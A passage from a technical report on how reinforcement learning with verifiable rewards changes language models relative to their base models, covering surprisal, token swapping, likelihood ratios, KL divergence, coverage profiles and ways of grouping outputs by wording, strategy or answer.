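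The maximum surprisal also grows with sample length. If one sampled token in 2,000 has a base probability below 0.0001, a 100-token sample contains such a token 5% of the time and a 5,000-token sample 92% of the time. A maximum of 9.2 nats would be unusual in the short sample and normal in the long one.

A spike may also come from a synonym. If the base model gives "Therefore" a probability of 0.7, "So" 0.2 and "Hence" 0.004, a tuned model that writes "Hence" produces a spike of 5.5 nats without changing the argument. A choice that decides whether the solution succeeds may have a surprisal of only 0.69 nats, as in the earlier example of 20 decisions between equally likely options, so surprisal doesn't measure how much depends on a token.

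### Scoring on the tuned model's prefix

The base model scores each token given the tuned model's earlier tokens. Suppose a tuned model starts a geometry proof by reflecting a triangle, an idea with a surprisal of 20 nats under the base model, and then writes 1,000 tokens of routine calculation. Given the reflection, the base model may assign high probability to every later step. The profile then has one short spike, an ordinary 99th percentile and almost no unlikely tokens, even though the base model would almost never start the proof this way.

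The total surprisal is still correct, because the probabilities of the steps multiply to the base model's probability for the whole output. But the prefix affects summaries that count positions. If the two models agree at 98% of positions along the tuned model's text, the base model would continue the same way at those positions given the tuned model's choices at the other 2%. This happens even within words, as when the base model easily predicts the rest of "Chihuahua" from its first piece.

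The prefix may also explain one of Lin and colleagues' results. The chat model's tokens became increasingly predictable to the base model as each answer went on, and near the end their base probability could be close to 1. Given the beginning of a polite, well-organised answer, a base model is likely to assign high probability to more text of the same kind. Lin and colleagues took the trend as further evidence that tuning is superficial, though they also note that the untuned model answers fluently after the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

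Akgül and colleagues avoided this problem by using the base model's own text, but their method has the opposite limitation. If the base model never generates the reflection, its text never reaches the steps that follow, and the method misses any changes in them.

Comparing the models on text written by each of them helps show whether a pattern comes from the prefix. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) did this for a Gemma model trained to make fewer false claims. The average KL divergence per token was 10% to 20% larger on unsupported claims than on supported ones, whichever model had written the text. This suggests that the pattern does not come from the prefix, but the difference is small and the results varied a lot with the random seed.

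### Swapping tokens between the models

A profile shows where the models differ but not whether the difference affects the answer. Token swapping tests this. One model generates the response, but at selected positions a token from the other model replaces its own, and the first model continues from the altered text.

Meng and colleagues swapped tokens wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold between 0.03 and 0.1. They put tuned tokens into the base model's responses and base tokens into the tuned model's. The table gives the number of swaps per response that was enough to roughly match the other model's accuracy. It excludes swaps where both models produced the same token.

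| Test | Tokens inserted | Swaps per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | SimpleRL into base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME24 | Base into SimpleRL | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME24 | DAPO into base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME24 | Base into DAPO | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME25 | SimpleRL into base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
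| AIME25 | Base into SimpleRL | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME25 | DAPO into base | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME25 | Base into DAPO | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

Swapping enough tokens guarantees some recovery, because the mixture of the two models becomes the tuned model as the threshold approaches zero. Akgül and colleagues report that replacing every token on which the models disagreed matched the tuned model's accuracy exactly. They always chose the most likely token, so this procedure reproduces the tuned model's response word for word.

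The small number of swaps needed and the way the gains built up are more informative. Meng and colleagues also stopped after a set number of swaps and let the original model finish alone. Accuracy changed gradually as they allowed more swaps, in both directions. Even the first few had a measurable effect, so the improvement seems to come from many small choices rather than one decisive step.

The choice of positions matters too. When Meng and colleagues inserted DAPO tokens at random positions, accuracy rose much more slowly. That test is fairly easy to pass because the two models agree at most positions, where a swap changes nothing. Akgül and colleagues kept the positions where the models disagreed but inserted random tokens from the base model's top 20, and the result was no better than the base model alone. The lower-ranked of those tokens can be nonsense, so a fairer control would draw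 a second token from the base model at the same positions.

Akgül and colleagues also chose positions without consulting the tuned model, by swapping wherever the base model's entropy was above 1.2. This changed between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens. The swaps matched the tuned model's accuracy for one pair, came close for another and improved on the base model in the other two. The base model's uncertainty is therefore a good guide to where the important choices are, although the tuned model was still needed to make them.

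Huang and colleagues replaced a base token only if its Δ was strongly negative, meaning that it was much less likely under the tuned model than under the base model. Replacing between 5% and 11% of tokens brought all three pairs to within one percentage point of the tuned model's accuracy on AIME24. Selecting tokens by divergence took more replacements, and selecting by entropy took more still. Part of this advantage arises because the Δ rule keeps a base token that is already the likelier choice under the tuned model, while a divergence rule replaces it anyway.

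The swaps show that the base model can carry out most of a solution when another model makes a few of the choices, but none of these results means that the base model could easily have made the same choices itself. If each of the 38 SimpleRL tokens had a base probability of 0.2, the chance of the base model choosing all of them would be about 10⁻²⁷. That figure applies only to one exact set of choices, and the base model reaches correct answers in its own ways in 8% of its attempts.

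In the reverse swaps, many of the base tokens that ruined the tuned models' responses were sensible, and some meant practically the same as the tokens they replaced. Meng and colleagues conclude that small differences in wording can change the reasoning that follows. Another possible explanation is that each base token makes the text look a little more like the base model's own writing, and the tuned model continues in that style.

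Swapping can also reveal places where the base model can't continue from the tuned model's tokens. On a few problems, Huang and colleagues found that a small number of tuned tokens lowered accuracy before further replacements improved it. In some of these responses, they saw that the new tokens had introduced options unfamiliar to the base model, which then failed to continue coherently until the tuned model supplied more of the text.

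## The likelihood ratio between the two models

A surprisal profile shows how the base model scores a text that the tuned model wrote. The tuned model can score the same text, and subtracting one log-probability from the other gives the difference Δ at each token. Adding these differences over an output of n tokens gives the log likelihood ratio:

ln (π(y | x) / q(y | x)) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ.

A log ratio of 6.9 nats means the tuned model writes this exact output about 1,000 times as often as the base model. If the log ratio is negative, the base model writes it more often.

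Suppose that training changed just one probability in the five-token answer from the start of the report:

| Token | The | answer | is | 12 | (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Tuned model | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Δ (nats) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.89 | 0 |

The base model writes this answer about once in 62 samples and the tuned model about once in 3.4, so the likelihood ratio is 18. All of the difference comes from "12". Both models give the word "The" the same fairly low probability, so it doesn't affect the ratio.

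### Why padding and copying cancel

In an earlier example, 500 tokens of copied text lowered a response's perplexity from 1.49 to 1.23 and made the solution look more familiar than it was. If both models give each copied token a probability of 99%, those 500 tokens add zero to the log ratio. The same is true of a loop that both models would continue. The log ratio therefore doesn't require masking copied spans, matching lengths or choosing a compressor.

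The mathematics of RLVR gives some reason to expect this agreement. According to *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, when training rewards or penalises a token, it changes the model's scores in proportion to one minus the token's probability. The change for a token at 99% is therefore a fiftieth of the change for a token at 50%. Predictable tokens mostly stay as predictable as they were, unless updates for other tokens change them.

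The cancellation is complete only if both models give the copied tokens the same probability. If the base model gives each of 900 copied tokens 98% and the tuned model gives each nearly 100%, the copied part adds 18 nats to the log-likelihood ratio. The measure is right to include this difference, because the base model would copy all 900 tokens correctly only about once in 80 million attempts.

### A limit on how often the base model writes such outputs

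Let A be the set of all outputs with a ratio of N or more. Each of them satisfies q(y) ≤ π(y)/N, and adding this up over the whole set gives

q(A) ≤ π(A)/N ≤ 1/N.

On average, N samples from the base model contain at most one output with a likelihood ratio of N or more. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same step in a proof about picking the best of many samples.

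The limit on A covers all the high-ratio outputs together, including those nobody has sampled. Surprisal gives no such limit, because the base model may have so many outputs with a surprisal of 400 nats that it writes one every time. In the example of the 20 two-way decisions, the perfect solutions have a ratio of 2²⁰, so the base model writes one at most about once in a million attempts, even though its failed attempts have the same perplexity.

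Low ratios are evidence that the tuned model's outputs lie inside the base model's distribution. If 90% of those outputs have a ratio below 10, the base model must produce outputs from that set at least 9% of the time. Low perplexity is much weaker evidence, because greedy text has it as well.

### The average log ratio

The average log ratio over the tuned model's own outputs is the KL divergence from the tuned model to the base model:

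KL(π ‖ q) = average of ln (π(y | x) / q(y | x)), with y sampled from π.

When y is a whole output, researchers call the KL divergence sequence-level KL to distinguish it from the per-token version. A small divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 5,000 tokens.

The usual estimate is the mean log ratio over a sample of outputs from the tuned model. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) computed this estimate for every pair among eight instruction-tuned models, using one response per prompt from each model.

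KL also determines roughly how many base-model samples it takes to imitate the tuned model. Someone with only base-model samples can estimate how often the tuned model writes Python code. They weight each sample by its likelihood ratio and add up the weights of those that contain code, a method called importance sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that this takes about e^KL samples. Far fewer samples will probably miss most of what the tuned model writes, and their weights will add up to much less than they should.

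The theorem is this precise only if the tuned model's log ratios cluster around their mean. If they typically differ from the mean by s nats, a sample somewhat larger than e^(KL + s) is enough and one somewhat smaller than e^(KL − s) is not. The range between these two sizes can be very wide.

Chatterjee and Diaconis's binomial example suits a comparison of two models. Suppose a response involves 100 independent two-way choices, and the tuned model takes the first option 90% of the time where the base model takes it 50% of the time. The KL divergence is then 36.8 nats, which corresponds to about 10¹⁶ samples. The log ratios have a standard deviation of 6.6 nats, so the number actually needed could differ by a factor of several hundred or more. The more traditional calculation, based on the variance of the weights, would give about 3 × 10²¹ samples.

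All of these numbers apply to reproducing the tuned model's whole distribution. Finding one correct answer can take far fewer samples, because the base model may reach it in ways that the tuned model no longer uses.

### How the average hides a rare behaviour

Suppose that a base model would write 99% of its tuned model's outputs about as often as the tuned model does, while the other 1% have a log ratio of 50 nats. That 1% contributes 0.5 nats to the KL divergence, but the total is 0.49 because the ordinary outputs are slightly less frequent in the tuned model than in the base model. Since e^0.49 is 1.6, the rule of thumb suggests that a handful of base-model samples would be enough.

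This is about right for the ordinary 99% of outputs. But the base model writes the remaining 1% only about once in 5 × 10²³ samples (a rate of 0.01 × e⁻⁵⁰). KL doesn't capture this because it averages the logarithms of the weights, which dampens the effect of rare, very large ones, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out.

Chatterjee and Diaconis's condition fails here, since no output has a log ratio anywhere near 50 and near 0.49 at once. Their limit on the error contains twice the square root of the share of outputs whose log ratio is well above the mean. With a share of 1%, that term stays at 0.2 until the sample is astronomically large. (They warn that their limits may not be tight, and for most questions about the tuned model the real error would be nearer 1%.)

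If the tuned model always shows a behaviour, a KL divergence of 0.49 nats guarantees that the base model shows it at least e^(−0.49), or 61%, of the time, by the same rule that applied to Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher. But a low KL divergence guarantees almost nothing about what the tuned model does once in a hundred responses, and developers who look for dangerous behaviour often care most about rare cases.

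*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rule of thumb with an exact condition. For a series of increasingly hard problems, each with its own sample size n, the weighted estimate converges to the right value if and only if the likelihood ratio divided by n shrinks to zero for outputs drawn from the target distribution. Here the target is the tuned model, so nearly all of its outputs must have ratios much smaller than the number of base-model samples. Whether they do depends on how the ratios are distributed, and the average logarithm of the ratios can be a poor guide to this.

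### The coverage profile

Chen and colleagues define a measure that keeps the whole distribution of ratios. In the notation used here, their coverage profile is

Cov_N(π ‖ q) = the share of the tuned model's outputs with π(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N.

Despite the name, a high value means poor coverage, because the value is the share of the tuned model's output that the base model does not cover at level N. Coverage at level N is one minus this value, which is the share of the tuned model's output that the base model produces at more than 1/N of the tuned model's rate.

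The tuned model with the rare behaviour has the same KL divergence, 0.49 nats, as a model that has only become narrower. This second model has stopped writing 39% of what its base model writes and produces the rest in the same proportions as before, so every one of its outputs has a ratio of 1.63. The two models differ in their coverage profiles. The second model's is zero from N = 2 upwards, while the first model's stays at 1% up to N = 5 × 10²¹ because the first model does something its base model would almost never do.

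KL does limit the profile to some extent. Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1 + 1/N).

With a KL of 0.49 nats, at most 8.3% of outputs can have a ratio of 1,000 or more. In the example, 1% do. At a ratio threshold of N = e⁵⁰, the limit is also 1%, so no general bound based on KL alone could be much tighter at that threshold.

Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Every graph had four valid paths. One rule determined which path was used in 90% of the training problems, and the opposite rule determined it in the other 10%. Working out which rule applied was too hard for the model. The KL divergence from the data to the model kept falling during training because the model kept getting better at the common rule. Coverage improved at first, then worsened as the model assigned less probability to paths that followed the rarer rule. For large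 N, the chance of success within N attempts followed coverage more closely than KL, and the checkpoint with the lowest KL did not have the highest chance of success.

A second experiment varied the length of the paths. KL grew in proportion to length, but the coverage profile hardly changed. The growth came from a small share of problems that the model could not learn at all, whose contribution to KL rose with every extra step. Both experiments compare a model with its training data rather than a tuned model with its base model, and the tasks are artificial. Still, they show that the two measures diverge in actual networks, for reasons that would also apply to post-training.

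A good profile also guarantees that picking the best of enough base-model responses will nearly match the tuned model's average reward. Suppose that 5% of a tuned model's outputs have a ratio of 1,000 or more. If someone draws 9,210 responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward, a theorem by Chen and colleagues shows that their average reward will be at most 0.06 below the tuned model's. This holds for any task and any reward between 0 and 1.

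The theorem in the other direction only shows that, if many of the tuned model's outputs have high ratios, some reward exists on which picking the best of N base-model samples does badly. In the proof, that reward is 1 for exactly the high-ratio outputs and 0 for everything else. A real checker that accepts any correct answer is far more lenient, and the base model may satisfy it with other outputs. So a bad coverage profile doesn't establish that the base model can't match the tuned one, although a good profile is strong evidence that it can.

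Profiles can also be chained across stages of training, which helps when a study's "base" model has already been fine-tuned. Suppose no output of the final model has a ratio of 100 or more against the intermediate model, and 0.01% of the intermediate model's outputs have a ratio of 1,000 or more against the original model. Then at most 1% of the final model's outputs can have a ratio above 100,000 against the original.

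### Best-of-n selection as a reference

A log ratio of 5 nats is hard to judge without a reference point. Best-of-n selection is a good one because it involves no training. A program draws n responses from the base model, gives each a reward, and returns the one with the highest reward. Every response it returns is a base-model sample, yet selection can raise the success rate a great deal.

The likelihood ratio of best-of-n selection against the base model never exceeds n. To come out as the winner, an output has to be among the n samples, and the probability of that is at most n × q(y). The KL divergence is lower still:

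KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

Many papers used this formula as though it were the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is only an upper bound. The paper's simplest counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The selection can at most pick the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without bound as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the samples almost always differ from one another, as they do when responses are long.

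Their proof assumes that no two outputs have the same reward, so it doesn't cover a checker that gives only 1 or 0. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the limit under a weaker assumption that allows ties. With ties, the true divergence can be well below the limit. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the program picks at random among the correct responses, best-of-1,000 succeeds 63% of the time and has a divergence of 3.7 nats, compared with a limit of 5.9 nats.

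A tuned model whose log ratios stay below 6.9 nats has therefore moved no further from its base model, on any output, than best-of-1,000 selection could. If its KL divergence is 10 nats, best-of-n selection would need an n of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for image generators, estimating how many base-model images per prompt a perfect picker would need to match a single image from the model after reinforcement learning.

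### How to measure the ratio

The measurement starts with outputs from the tuned model. Both models score every token of each output, including the end marker, given the same prompt. The log ratio is the sum of the per-token differences in log probability between the two models.

Both sets of probabilities have to be for the same decoding settings. For example, the tuned model could be an exact copy of the base model but sample at temperature 0.6, while the base model's scores are for temperature 1. With the four words that could follow "So long and thanks for", this mismatch alone adds an average of 0.045 nats per token to the log ratio, or 45 nats over 1,000 such tokens. Truncation makes the problem worse, since a single token that the base model's sampler would drop makes the ratio infinite. One solution is to generate and score everything at temperature 1 without truncation. Another is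 to apply the same settings to both models and report separately how many outputs have an infinite ratio.

Small numerical errors also add up. An error of 0.001 nats per token, always with the same sign, becomes 5 nats over 5,000 tokens, which changes the ratio by a factor of about 150. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel and leave about 0.07 nats. Errors with a consistent sign are more likely if the two models run in different software. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026), for example, scored one model with the transformers library and the other with vLLM, a program for running models quickly. Using different software makes sense if the software is part of the comparison, but in a study of training it could add differences that training did not cause. The transformers model also ran in bfloat16, a number format that represents values near 20 only in steps of 0.125. A quick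 check is to pass the base model through both pipelines and confirm that its log ratio against itself is close to zero.

The same paper limits each log ratio to between −50 and 50 before converting it to a ratio, to keep the calculation stable. A coverage profile is better made from the log ratios themselves, without limits, because the cap would record an output at 60 nats and one at 200 as the same value.

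Results should include quantiles, such as the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles, as well as the mean. In the example with the rare behaviour, a sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of containing none of the unusual ones, and the estimated KL would then be about zero. A sample with two unusual outputs would give an estimate of about 1 nat, twice the estimate from a sample with one. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 300 outputs.

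In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the ratio for models that work through a task over many turns. They used Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The computer's replies have the same probability whichever model typed the command, so the replies cancel in the ratio, as copied text does.

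The tuned model's individual actions had an average surprisal of 12.2 nats under the base model, compared with 10.3 for the base model's own actions, so each action looked fairly ordinary. But over a whole successful attempt, the tuned model's log ratio reached about 228 nats, or a ratio of about 10⁹⁹. Zhu and colleagues conclude that each step is plausible under the base model, which would almost never produce the whole sequence. Accumulation over many turns probably explains much of the difference, but the log ratio also includes the reasoning the model wrote before each action, which the surprisals leave out.

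They also report a log ratio of about 26 nats for the base model's own successful attempts, which is far too high and suggests some caution about the 228 nats. If those attempts had been sampled from the same probabilities used to score them, the average ratio would equal the tuned model's success rate divided by the base model's, and the average log ratio could not exceed the logarithm of that number. For 26 nats, the tuned model would have to succeed about 200 billion times as often as the base model. A likely cause is that the attempts were sampled at a lower temperature than the one used for scoring. Low temperatures favour likely tokens, and a sharpened model gives those tokens even more probability than its base model does. The same mismatch could account for some of the 228 nats, though it would have to be very large to account for most of them.

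### What a high ratio mixes together

The ratio requires probabilities from both models. The laboratory that trained the models has these probabilities, but outside researchers usually can't get them for closed models. For text from people or from another company's model, only the base model's probabilities are available.

Even with perfect measurements, a high ratio does not show what changed. For a correct output, the log ratio splits exactly into two parts:

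ln (π(y) / q(y)) = ln (P_π / P_q) + ln (π(y | correct) / q(y | correct)),

where P_π and P_q are the two models' success rates on the problem. The first part is the gain in success. The second shows how much more the tuned model favours this particular output among all the correct ones.

If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the part of the log ratio that comes from a higher success rate can't exceed 6.9 nats, however good the tuned model becomes. Ideal reweighting by a reward of 1 or 0 changes only this part, because it multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor. So if correct solutions typically have a log ratio of 50 nats, at least 43 of those nats must come from a changed preference for certain wordings, methods or layouts.

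Such preferences can be about wording alone. Suppose the base model has 1,000 equally likely ways to phrase the same solution, and training makes the model always use one of them. The log ratio of that phrasing is 6.9 nats, the same as for a correct solution whose probability training raises from 0.001 to 1.

Tuned models settle on particular phrasings. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by RLVR, on 120 AIME problems. Across 16 responses per problem, the base model averaged 15.6 distinct openings and the tuned model averaged 3.2, nearly always some form of "Alright, I have this problem". When the researchers forced the base model to begin with "Alright", its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the way to the tuned model's 19.3%. The word contains no mathematics but still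 affects accuracy, which is a reason not to subtract its contribution from the ratio as a mere habit of style.

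## Wording, strategy or answer: what counts as the same output

A base model might reach the right answer in one attempt out of three and still assign a negligible probability to any single long solution. To find out whether a tuned model does something new, researchers therefore have to decide which outputs count as the same and add up the probabilities within each group.

Researchers can count two outputs as the same if they share their wording, their strategy or their final answer. The choice can reverse the conclusion, since a tuned model may use new wording for a strategy the base model already uses, or an unusual strategy to reach an answer that the base model often guesses.

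### Why larger groups hide differences

Suppose a base model gets a problem wrong 80% of the time, solves it by algebra 18% of the time and solves it by geometry 2% of the time. In each case, half of its responses are formal and half are casual. Training lowers wrong answers to 20%, raises correct solutions by algebra and by geometry to 40% each, and makes every response formal.

| Outputs count as the same if they share | Base model | Tuned model | KL divergence (nats) | Largest ratio |
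|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result, method and style | 0.40, 0.40, 0.09, 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.20, 0, 0.40, 0, 0.40, 0 | 1.93 | 40 |
| Result and method | 0.80, 0.18, 0.02 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 1.24 | 20 |
| Result only | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.83 | 4 |

Merging groups can never raise the KL divergence. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality, and it follows from an exact split:

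KL over outputs = KL over groups + average KL within groups,

where the average weights each group by the tuned model's probability for it. No KL divergence is negative, so the divergence over groups can't exceed the divergence over outputs. In the example, the new preference for formal writing accounts for 0.69 nats and the shift from algebra towards geometry for 0.41. Each disappears from the total when the groups ignore it.

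The divergence between two models' texts is at least as large as the divergence between their answers, and it can be large even when their answers barely diverge. In the extreme case, if all outputs are put into one group, the measured divergence is zero for any two models.

The coverage profile doesn't follow this rule at every threshold. Suppose the base model gives two outputs a probability of 0.001 each, and the tuned model gives them 0.5 and 0.3. Only the first has a tuned-to-base probability ratio of 400 or more, so the profile at 400 is 50%. Merging the two outputs gives a ratio of exactly 400, which raises the profile to 80%.

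The inequality is also about true probabilities, not estimates. Two sets of a thousand long responses from the same model will probably share no exact text, so a naive estimate based on exact matches would put the model's overlap with itself at zero.

Variety at one level also doesn't reliably predict variety at another. Skywork-OR1-7B is more predictable from token to token than AceReason-7B, but Wu and colleagues found that its final answers were slightly more varied (an entropy of 0.54 nats, against 0.50 for AceReason-7B).

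### Wording

The usual way to compare wording is to count n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with DAPO and with GRPO, both RLVR methods. At several checkpoints they sampled 32 responses to each of 300 training problems, and the variety of n-grams fell steadily. They also looked for three-word runs that recur across responses to the same problem. Some restated the question and others were stock phrases such as "Let's denote the", but symbolic steps increased fastest. Between steps 50 and 200, the count of recurring symbolic runs rose from 856 to 4,673 on training problems and from 840 to 3,476 on problems the model had not trained on.

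These counts compare a model's responses with one another, whereas the Creativity Index, introduced in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024), compares a text with a large collection of web pages. For a minimum length L, a word counts as new if it isn't part of any run of L or more words found in the collection. L-uniqueness is the share of new words, and the index adds it up over a range of lengths. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a set of creativity tests, instead averages it over lengths 5 to 12. If a 20-word sentence contains one eight-word phrase from the collection and no other match, 60% of its words are new at lengths 5 to 8 and all are new at lengths 9 to 12, so it scores 0.8.

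ProRL uses the index to argue that long reinforcement learning makes a model's reasoning more novel. But the index compares the tuned model's output with a corpus, not with its base model's output. A base model writes plenty of sentences that appear nowhere on the web, so a high-scoring output may be one that the base model produces routinely. A tuned model could also score low while using a method that its base model almost never tries, if it wrote the method out in stock phrases.

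Phrases that ProRL's base model picked up from DeepSeek-R1 also count as new if the corpus lacks them. Lu and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-4, whose training data went beyond their corpus. They replaced the corpus with text from three other models, which they had prompted with 150,000 sentences. Replacing it with text from the base model would make the index measure how far outputs depart from that model. Fresh base-model samples would also contain some unmatched phrases, so they would have to be scored too, as a reference.

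Lu and colleagues compared three base models with versions trained on human feedback. The index fell by an average of 30.1% when only exact matches counted, but by 8.9% when close paraphrases counted too. They suspect that the models had settled on a style people prefer. The paraphrase version is harder to rely on because someone has to choose how similar two phrases must be to count as a match. *CreativityPrism* leaves it out, partly for its cost and partly because the results depend so much on that choice.

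### Strategy

Most of the dispute is about strategies, but a program can't read a strategy off a text as it can a word or a final answer. People can label strategies, though not for many thousands of long solutions, so large studies tend to use models or automatic clustering instead. (In some artificial tasks, a program can check each step against a known rule.)

Zhang and colleagues clustered responses by the symbolic runs they shared. Most training problems had two to four clusters after RLVR, which suggests that training leaves a few standard solutions rather than one. About 45% of training problems had at most two clusters, compared with 22% of problems the model had not trained on. However, a cluster does not necessarily represent a single method, because responses that use different methods can share symbolic runs if they name their variables alike, and responses that use the same method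 can look different if they name them differently.

Labelling errors matter most when a strategy is rare. Suppose a base model never uses a certain strategy and the tuned model uses it in 30% of its responses. A labeller that misses 10% of the real cases and wrongly reports the strategy in 2% of the other responses will find it in 2% of the base model's responses and 28% of the tuned model's. A strategy that training created will then look like one that training made 14 times more frequent. The data-processing inequality applies here again, since it covers labels with random errors as long as the labels depend only on the text. Lee and colleagues' keyword search found a proof by contradiction in 0.7% of solutions before training, a rate low enough for false matches to be a concern.

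Real error rates can be much higher than 2%. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label mistakes in solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and its labels were 57.8% accurate when checked against those of human annotators. Half of the test responses contained no mistakes, so a labeller that never reported one would have been right about 50% of the time. Some of GPT-4o's errors arose because translating the solutions into formal logic hid formatting problems. GPT-4o was labelling mistakes rather than strategies, but recognising the method behind a competition solution may well be no easier.

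### Overlap between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, and similar texts usually get similar lists. Researchers can compare outputs by the distance between their embeddings, without having to name the strategy each one uses. Zhang and colleagues found that responses to the same problem became more similar during RLVR, both in their embeddings and in their wording.

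Distances can also give a version of support. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) developed the method for images. With the base model as the reference, it works as follows:

1. Sample outputs from both models and compute their embeddings.
2. Draw a ball around each base-model output that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other base-model outputs. Together, these balls form the base model's region.
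3. Precision is the share of the tuned model's outputs that fall inside this region.
4. Build the tuned model's region in the same way. Recall is the share of the base model's outputs that fall inside it.

Low precision would then suggest that the tuned model produces outputs unlike any in the base model's sample, and low recall would suggest that it no longer produces some of what the base model did.

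Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, applied the method to text, using 4,000 samples, GPT-2 embeddings and k = 4. Measured against web text, chat models had higher precision and lower recall than models without chat training. They also compared models with each other on 50 creative writing prompts. With Llama-2 70B Chat as the reference, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83, so nearly all of Mistral's texts fell inside the region covered by Llama's texts, but they covered only part of that region. The same calculation could compare a tuned model with its base model.

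One outlier can badly distort the region. Suppose the embeddings are one-dimensional and five base-model outputs lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. With k = 1, the ball around 10 has a radius of 7 and covers 3 to 17, so a tuned output at 16 counts as inside the region even though the nearest base-model output is 6 away. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives an extreme case, in which a generator that reproduces only the two training examples farthest apart can score 1 on both precision and recall.

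The opposite error occurs in spaces with many dimensions. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) drew two sets of points from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution and measured a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67. If text embeddings behaved this way, about a third of a tuned model's outputs would look new even if training had changed nothing. The size of the error depends on the data, so it is best to compare the tuned model's precision with that of one set of base-model samples against another.

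Like strict support, these measures do not account for how often outputs occur. When Naeem and colleagues shifted a generator of handwritten digits towards zeros, recall did not reflect the loss of variety until more than 90% of its output was zeros. They propose a replacement called coverage, which is unrelated to the likelihood-ratio coverage of the previous section. It uses balls drawn around the reference samples only, and measures the share of them that contain at least one sample from the other model. If both sets are large, equal in size and from the same distribution, the expected value is about 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.97 for k = 5, regardless of the number of dimensions. To look for new behaviour, one would draw the balls around the tuned model's outputs and count how many contain a base-model output.

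There is no formula for choosing an embedding, and the choice can change the scores. For generated recordings of spoken digits, Naeem and colleagues measured a recall of 0.029 using a network trained on photographs and 0.572 using a small untrained network. Le Bronnec and colleagues got consistent results from several text embeddings, but they were comparing general writing. A sound proof and a flawed one on the same topic share most of their words, so they may have nearly the same embedding. The scores also describe whole sets of outputs and, as *Rarity Score* (2022) points out, are hard to apply to a single output.

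### Answers and lucky guesses

Outputs are easiest to group by final answer, because a program can check it. But a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer.

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, measured how much this can matter. In one of their tasks, activity scheduling, the model is given 5 to 16 activities with start and end times and has to choose as many as possible without overlaps. They kept only problems with a single best schedule, so that a program could check both the schedule and the number of activities in it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, with a reward only for the right number of activities. They then sampled 256 responses to each of 462 test problems.

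| Share of problems solved | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Right number in at least one response | close to 1 | slightly lower |
| Exact schedule in at least one response | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Right number by majority vote | about 0.24 | about 0.68 |
| Exact schedule by majority vote | 0.004 | 0.34 |

The first row shows no gain from training beyond what the starting model could already do, while in the second row the trained model solves more than four times as many problems. The number is at most 16, so 256 guesses will nearly always include it, but guessing the exact schedule by luck is much harder. Part of the gap may come from following instructions, because the check required the activities in order of their end times and counted the right activities in the wrong order as a failure.

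Even a correct schedule doesn't show which method produced it. The standard method sorts the activities by end time and repeatedly takes the next one that fits, and responses often began with what looked like a sorted list. After the model was trained with a reward for the exact schedule, the majority vote was correct for 72% of problems, but only 2% of responses had a correctly sorted list. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the written sorting step did not reliably determine the result.

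The result was weaker on the second task, which was to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, meaning the longest rising series that can be made by skipping numbers in the list. When rewarded only for the subsequence's length, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning. Its majority vote on the length improved, but it did worse than the starting model at giving the exact subsequence. A small bonus for keeping the reasoning format did not fix this. Rewarding the subsequence itself worked much better, raising the majority vote's exact matches from about 8% to at least 40%.

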